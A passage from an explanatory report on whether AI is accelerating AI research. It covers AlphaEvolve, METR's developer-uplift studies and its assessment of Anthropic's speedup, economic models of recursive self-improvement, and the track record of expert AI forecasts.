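5. AlphaEvolve stores the best versions, plus some that are merely different, and the cycle starts again.

It keeps the different programs because the top-scoring one may have no room left to improve, while a slightly worse one may.

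One of Google's uses for it was assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing machines that, by Google's account, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google reported several other gains:

- Code for multiplying matrices ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
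- Code for the attention calculation on GPUs ran up to 32.5% faster.
- AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method researchers had built on since 1969 needed 49.
- On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

Gemini therefore helped to speed up its own training, which makes AlphaEvolve a real but tiny example of an AI-assisted research loop. A large gain on one part of a job can add little overall if that part takes up little of the total time. Making the code run 23% faster cut total training time by only 1%, so that code can't have taken up much more than a twentieth of the time to begin with.

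A larger limitation is that AlphaEvolve depends on a scoring program. It will improve whatever the program measures, and it needs to test thousands of versions, so each test has to use little compute. This suits a scheduling formula much better than new network designs, because a search that tested every version on a small model would discard designs that work better only at scale.

### Research without a score

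In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two NeurIPS projects whose results were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. A check on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

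Two papers is a very small sample. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two ordinary human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The original authors may also have favored their own approach to the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

Still, the result fits what the laboratories reported about themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported that the speedup was in engineering rather than in research judgment. An agent that can run any experiment saves a researcher a good deal of time even if it can't tell which results matter.

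### What programmers believe and what METR timed

The simplest way to measure uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's output, is to ask people, but they seem to be bad at estimating it.

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

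This result is now out of date, and METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) already described it as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. METR repeated the trial in late 2025, and developers who had also taken part in the first one took about 18% less time with AI, although the 95% range ran from 38% less to 9% more. The effect then became harder to measure because developers didn't want to work without their AI tools. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, writes that this eventually made a randomised trial impossible.

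METR therefore returned to surveys, questioning 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It distinguished speed from value, which people tend to confuse. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, while value is how much more useful the work is with it. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days, but if the project didn't need the display, the large gain in speed adds very little value.

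The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. In response to one version, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a 2-fold gain for March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027.

Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at finished work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

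### From a researcher's output to the pace of progress

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from something Anthropic could count. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research that would imply, using a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half, and AI helped with nothing else, eight times as much code would mean 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa also tried versions in which coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. The result hardly changed, because researchers' choices about how much code to write already reflect how useful code is to them.

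The weak point of this estimate is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they had AI. If Anthropic's staff do the same, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa then gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. People may also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. His best guess is that coding tools alone give an uplift of about 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

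An uplift of 2.5 doesn't make overall progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute, and AI tools don't give a laboratory more chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55). Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The two exponents are guesses, but the formula explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace while its researchers felt far more than twice as productive.

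### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much.

METR staff then worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

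The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

News reports give two different ranges for this result because METR published two, and they answer different questions:

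- **1.5 to 2.8 times** is the 95% confidence interval for the AECI. It covers statistical uncertainty about the two rates.
- **1.3 to 3 times** is METR's judgment about how much faster Anthropic's models are really improving at well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It also allows for the index being a poor guide.

The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included, especially when the series is short. In Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, the AECI had gone from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old one. The later estimate uses more models, including three unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that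 these three finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own figure in its system card for Haiku 5.5, which didn't include the newest models, was 1.7 times.

The acceleration doesn't appear across all developers' models taken together. Epoch AI's index for the whole field kept rising at its earlier pace of roughly 15 points a year. The index can't include unreleased models, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's released models also sped up.

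### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, which kept growing but at no higher rate than before. METR subjectively estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Hiring could explain some of the rest, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*.

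Without the extra help from AI, Anthropic's pace would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18, times the old one. Its actual pace was 1.9 times the old one, so the extra help made it about 1.6 times as fast. Replacing 1.9 with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speedup of 1.2 to 2.1 times. Kwa's very different method gave a similar result, about 1.7, which is reassuring, but both calculations rely on a large guess and describe the same company.

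The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift would make progress almost four times as fast. The benchmark estimates are all well below that unless the faster trend is assumed to start with Opus 4.6.

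METR also warned that the AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. It could instead understate the improvement if it misses some real-world gains.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but most of the evidence it found most informative isn't public because Anthropic removed it. According to Xataka, the removed passages covered forecasts for future models, an analysis of several bottlenecks, how much training had sped up, and how progress divided between compute, data and algorithms. METR could say that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore have to take much of the 80% on trust, and METR's own team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

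### Another explanation for Anthropic's speedup

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may not have come from AI helping with research. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which could be the effect of the same change in training, made a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's doubling, because the assistants weren't good enough in 2024.

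This fits the field-wide index well. OpenAI led at first and Anthropic then overtook it, while the best available score kept rising at about the same rate. METR accepts part of the argument. It says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But it claims that AI explains most of the acceleration *now*. Most of the internal data behind that claim are in the passages Anthropic removed.

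Todd had suggested instead that the jump that came with Mythos Preview might have happened because Anthropic spent unusually heavily on training that model. METR's finding on compute counts against this, and so does a December statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train.

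Pretraining loss offers a partial test of nostalgebraist's explanation. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, the main training run, so a speedup that came only from reasoning training should not affect the loss curve. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses since its early models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 凤凰网 reports that an internal model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model. That suggests reasoning training doesn't fully explain the speedup, but it is only one model, and more compute would also lower its loss.

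### Has Anthropic's pace doubled because of AI?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short of" such a doubling. In September, according to Mowshowitz, its system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, still short of a doubling.

An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the company's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold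 for dramatic acceleration.

McCandlish replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". In his full statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

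On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the system card's assessment is of a single model, while the statement to investors is about where the company is heading.

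METR's central figures suggest that Anthropic's determination depended on its expectations. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace has to reach about 2.7 times the old pace before AI alone has doubled it. That pace is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

### What OpenAI's models show

OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster than before, but OpenAI attributes only a small part of the speedup to AI. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the right next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

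Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) gives a plausible but unproven history in which OpenAI struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, solved the problem in early 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated ideas and a large stock of unused chips all at once. It relies only on ordinary human research, and gw argues that anyone who favours automation as the explanation should have to show why this account fails.

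If a company's progress can speed up sevenfold mainly for reasons other than automation, a twofold speedup at Anthropic is by itself weak evidence of automation. METR's case depends on the interviews and internal records as well as the benchmark trend.

Pachocki says that AI made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models. On 17 November, OpenAI rated one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement in the model's system card. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company, and its sister model, Sol, falls short of the rating. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined High as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reserved a higher level, Critical, for systems that could do the research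 themselves.

### New directions or faster optimisation?

Nearly all documented gains come from improving something that people had already decided to improve. AlphaEvolve made existing code faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting them rather than making its own contributions, although METR saw signs that this would change soon. OpenAI hasn't described the design contributions in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they were refinements or new ideas.

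The best evidence that AI can do more comes from mathematics. Pachocki describes a model answering, one after another, questions that he and his colleagues had thought about for years. Some of those answers must have needed real invention. But people posed the questions, and a proof is objectively right or wrong. A choice of direction in AI research is harder to check, since a new kind of network may need years of work before it beats the old one. Pachocki treats a similar wave of discoveries in pretraining as a future possibility, perhaps as soon as 2027.

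Faster optimisation could still produce surprises. If AI lets researchers run several times as many experiments, they will test more of the overlooked combinations, including some that nobody would have spent a month programming by hand. Krizhevsky's year of adjusting AlexNet was mostly work of this kind.

But thousands of agents running on one model may well share its blind spots. So, like research groups that follow the same leaders, they could make far fewer independent attempts than there are agents. A model trained on the published literature may also tend to agree with it.

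## Could AI-assisted research keep accelerating, or will it slow down?

AI-assisted research could keep accelerating, but nothing published by late 2026 shows that it would do so without more chips and staff every year. In a rough calculation from 2026, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is little more than half as strong as it would need to be to sustain acceleration by itself, though plausible changes to the inputs reverse that conclusion. Even a strong feedback loop would probably do more to speed up work on known methods than to find new ones.

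### Good's argument of 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a runaway acceleration. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that outdoes every human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again.
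4. There would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. People, AI agents, automatic tests and chips can form it together, as long as the improvements from one round help with the next. The strong form, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

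Good's argument is weak at its last step. Each machine may be able to design a better one, but the argument doesn't establish how much better, or how long the design takes. If every new machine is 10% better at research but each improvement is 20% harder to find than the last, progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that self-improvement may run short of something the machines can't supply.

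### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Jones's equation for discovery can be used to work out when the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow AI research. In the equation, the efficiency of AI methods (A) grows at the rate θ × I^λ / A^β, where I is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how much harder ideas get to find.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed set of chips. If better methods make AI twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in step with A, so A can take the place of I:

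growth rate of A = θ × A^λ / A^β = θ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If they are equal, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If λ is smaller, growth fades.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.75 throughout and assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 0.75 | Months if β = 1 |
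|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.1 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| All four | 37.7 | 48.0 | 63.4 |

Ideas get harder to find even when β is 0.5. The fourth doubling then takes nearly five times as much research as the first, but eight times as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise notes that each improvement can need more work while progress still speeds up in calendar time.

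If the pattern for β = 0.5 continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would occur in a little over six years. That can't happen because chips and energy are finite. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to bend the curve into an S-shape long before then, but they say nobody knows where the bend would come.

The estimates from Erdil's team don't settle which column applies. Four of their five central values for λ/β are above 1, which would mean acceleration, but the best-measured one, for chess, is below 1. Some of the gains behind the machine-learning estimates probably came from extra compute and would stop if the number of chips stopped growing.

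The change from human to AI research could be abrupt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive work AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. If people supply 100 units of research effort every year, and AI supplies one unit in the first year and grows tenfold annually, the totals for the first four years are 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. The total barely changes between the first and second years, then rises tenfold by the fourth. This example assumes that a unit of AI effort can fully replace a unit of human effort, but so far AI replaces people much better in some parts of research than in others.

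### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80 days of a 100-day research project ten times as fast, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

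Widening the range of work that AI does can therefore matter more than making AI faster. If AI did 90% of the work at ten times the old speed, the project would go 5.3 times as fast, compared with 5 times as fast if AI did only 80% of the work but did it instantly.

The law applies to a fixed list of tasks. In practice, researchers who can produce code and analysis with little effort will choose projects that use a lot of both, which raises the speedup somewhat.

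Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the methods themselves. Suppose half the compute used in training goes to one process and half to another, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI reduced the second process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can't get more than twice as fast. The result would be a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates, then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part as well. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

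A test by METR produced a small spurt of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT, the same sort of contest that produced Muon. The agents found some savings very cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where it flattens is unreliable.

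Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, as each of Krizhevsky's AlexNet trials did. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI takes over research completely (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026).

### Would a shortage of experiments stop it?

The longest-running dispute is over whether AI research can keep accelerating without more compute for experiments. Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought argue that a software-only acceleration is plausible, with methods improving faster and faster while the number of chips stays the same. Ege Erdil and others writing for Epoch AI have argued that scarce compute for experiments would limit it.

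A shortage of chips could limit AI-assisted research. Leading laboratories already spend most of their research compute on experiments. If the number of researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as many chips, and most would have ideas they couldn't test.

How much that matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace an experiment. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important. Here is how much research a laboratory would get from more researchers with the same chips:

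| Can thought replace experiments? | With 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 2 times | 2 times |
| To some extent | 10 times | 100 times |
| Completely | About 50 times | About 5,000 times |

The top row is Amdahl's law again, with half the work still done at its old speed. (In economists' terms, the rows have elasticities of substitution of 0.5, 1 and infinity, from top to bottom.) The formula Kwa used to turn researchers' output into a pace of progress belongs in the middle row, with slightly different weights.

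Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which row is right by studying how AI laboratories' use of researchers and compute responded to their relative prices. Their answer depended on the model. Researchers could replace compute fairly easily in one version, but not in another where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

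The dispute is mainly over the difference between those two versions. Under Kwa's formula, research effort with a fixed supply of chips grows only as A^0.55, so acceleration requires λ/β to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Of the five central estimates from Erdil's team, four exceed 1 but only one exceeds 1.8.

Davidson's side can reasonably reply that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method reaches a given result with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests of that kind, and the lower threshold applies again. AI researchers might also choose their tests more carefully and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

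However, this works only if small tests are informative. The transformer and the Chinchilla balance of data and parameters show much of their value only in large runs. A test that requires 10²⁵ FLOP to be convincing needs the same number of chips no matter how efficient the methods become. In the most extreme case Cunningham and colleagues consider, better methods help only if there is enough training compute to use them. With a fixed number of chips, capabilities would eventually stop improving.

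They also suggest a way to cope with a fixed supply of chips. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If its supply were fixed, a laboratory would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some university groups do now. This seems reasonable, but no leading laboratory has had to try it, and there may be fewer such methods to find.

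A laboratory could narrow the disagreement considerably by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and a cheaper version that gives teams extra AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask the laboratory's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

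### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop at once. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep it going, with no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. That depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- **The return to research** is how much methods improve when research effort grows. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. It plays the part of λ/β.
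- **The gain in capability** is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, whenever efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).
- **The gain in research effort** from one more ECI point is the number nobody knows.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so the unknown number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

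Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% a point. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087, or about 0.56, which is well below 1. The true figure could be lower still, since the fourfold uplift is self-reported and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high.

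Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), describe this calculation as very loose and a first draft. A different figure for efficiency gains could also easily reverse its result. The threefold yearly gain covers only the main training run. Using Anson Ho's broader guess of tenfold raises the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and lowers the threshold from 15% to 7%, which the estimated 9% would exceed.

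Other changes make self-sustaining acceleration seem less likely. The top of the range in METR's survey of the value of AI-assisted work was a twofold uplift. If that was the true uplift, each ECI point added only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, the return to research has fallen unless methods are improving correspondingly faster.

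An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining when they measured it, but that it seemed to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

### What METR's November findings change

About two months after the September version of the paper, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. This doesn't prove that the loop had become self-sustaining, because a weaker loop can produce the same result as long as other inputs keep growing.

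Suppose new chips and staff would improve methods by 1% on their own. With a loop strength of 0.56, the better methods make research productive enough to add another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The gains add up to about 2.3%, which is 1% divided by (1 − 0.56). A laboratory that keeps buying chips and hiring people would therefore settle at more than twice the pace it would have without the loop. If it stopped buying and hiring, progress would slow.

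AI's help appears to have made Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. A loop with a strength of only 0.38 would eventually produce that speedup, but a loop with a strength above 1 would also produce it at some point as the speedup grew, so one measurement isn't enough to distinguish the two. That would take several more measurements, or a period in which Anthropic's compute and staff stayed constant while its progress continued to accelerate.

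METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's view on bottlenecks may be more important. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months, but its assessment changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in it. The finding makes an early stall less likely, but it is weak evidence about whether progress could continue with a fixed supply of chips, because nobody expects Anthropic's supply to stay fixed next year.

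Better measurements may not arrive soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Money can strengthen the loop too, because revenue from better models pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that including this effect makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, although building data centres takes longer than changing code. Relying on new data centres also exposes the loop to politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

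### Faster progress on a known path, or a jump to a new one?

Faster progress can produce a breakthrough without a new kind of method. In the accelerating case above, efficiency rises 16-fold in about 38 months. A forecaster who had seen only the first doubling and expected one every year would have predicted a ninefold rise. The gap starts small and widens with each doubling. Some abilities appear only when a model gets every step of a task right, so a model that is somewhat better than expected can suddenly do things that forecasters had thought were years away.

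The loop is most likely to produce this kind of surprise because it works best on tasks that a computer can score. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the gains might stay narrow. AI would get steadily better at improving algorithms, while abilities that are harder to test, such as learning quickly in an unfamiliar setting, would improve at the old pace.

A jump to a new method depends more on which ideas people or machines think of trying than on how fast they test them. Suppose a field has 20 untested ideas, each with a 2% chance of leading to a major new method. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If AI runs the tests ten times as fast, the answer comes sooner, but the chance is still 33%. If AI also adds 20 equally good ideas, the chance rises to 55%.

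The evidence is mixed on whether AI can contribute such ideas. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In another study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. But a paper on four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

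Choosing well between two next steps also falls far short of proposing a line of research that most specialists would reject. An AI system that learns from scores or researchers' approval gets little reward for persisting with an unpopular idea, as Hinton did.

Narrow progress could still lead to a new method by accident. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to make models learn from very few examples and update themselves while in use. That would solve continual learning, the problem Sara Hooker's company is working on, and quickly turn narrow gains into broad ones.

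A stall might make an unexpected breakthrough more likely. If AI used up the easy improvements to today's methods, laboratories would have plenty of cheap AI labour and little left for it to do on those methods. Unfashionable ideas would then cost less to try, and researchers would give up less by pursuing them. Computer vision was in a similar position in 2012, when AlexNet competed against methods that had largely stopped improving.

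## How well have experts forecast AI advances?

Experts have forecast AI advances poorly, with large errors in both directions. From the 1950s to the 2010s, the best-known forecasts gave dates that were too early, but since about 2021 most forecasts of AI's test scores have been too low. Extending a measured trend by a year or two has worked best. Forecast dates for human-level AI can shift by half a century depending on how the question is worded. Hardly anyone has a record of predicting new methods.

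### Predictions that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. It took 40 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any machine Simon could have used. The goal was achievable, but Simon badly underestimated how much computing it needed.

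Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

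In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become good at finding particular signs of disease in scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025. That year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so a forecast about reading images was a poor guide to the future of the whole job.

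Promises of driverless cars failed partly because giving a good demonstration is much easier than running a reliable service. In 2012, seven years after the self-driving car Stanley crossed the desert, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla missed two deadlines set by Elon Musk, who promised in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

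### Predictions that came too late

In May 2014, Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a computer would beat a top professional without a head start. He guessed ten years, adding that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional, 22 months later.

A better-documented case began in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt then published the results:

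| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. But progress on the altered pictures was slower than they expected.

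The deadline also affected how bad the MATH forecast looked. The best published score was 6.9% until the last days of June 2022, when Google announced Minerva, a language model trained on scientific text. With a deadline a week earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Minerva combined a large existing model with suitable data and better ways of answering, so someone could have foreseen it, but not from the published scores.

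Steinhardt scored a second round of forecasts in 2023. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did worst and again expected too little progress on MMLU.

### The habit of saying "twenty years"

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assessed past forecasts of human-level AI using 257 published predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date. More than a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as those still open. The data didn't support the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

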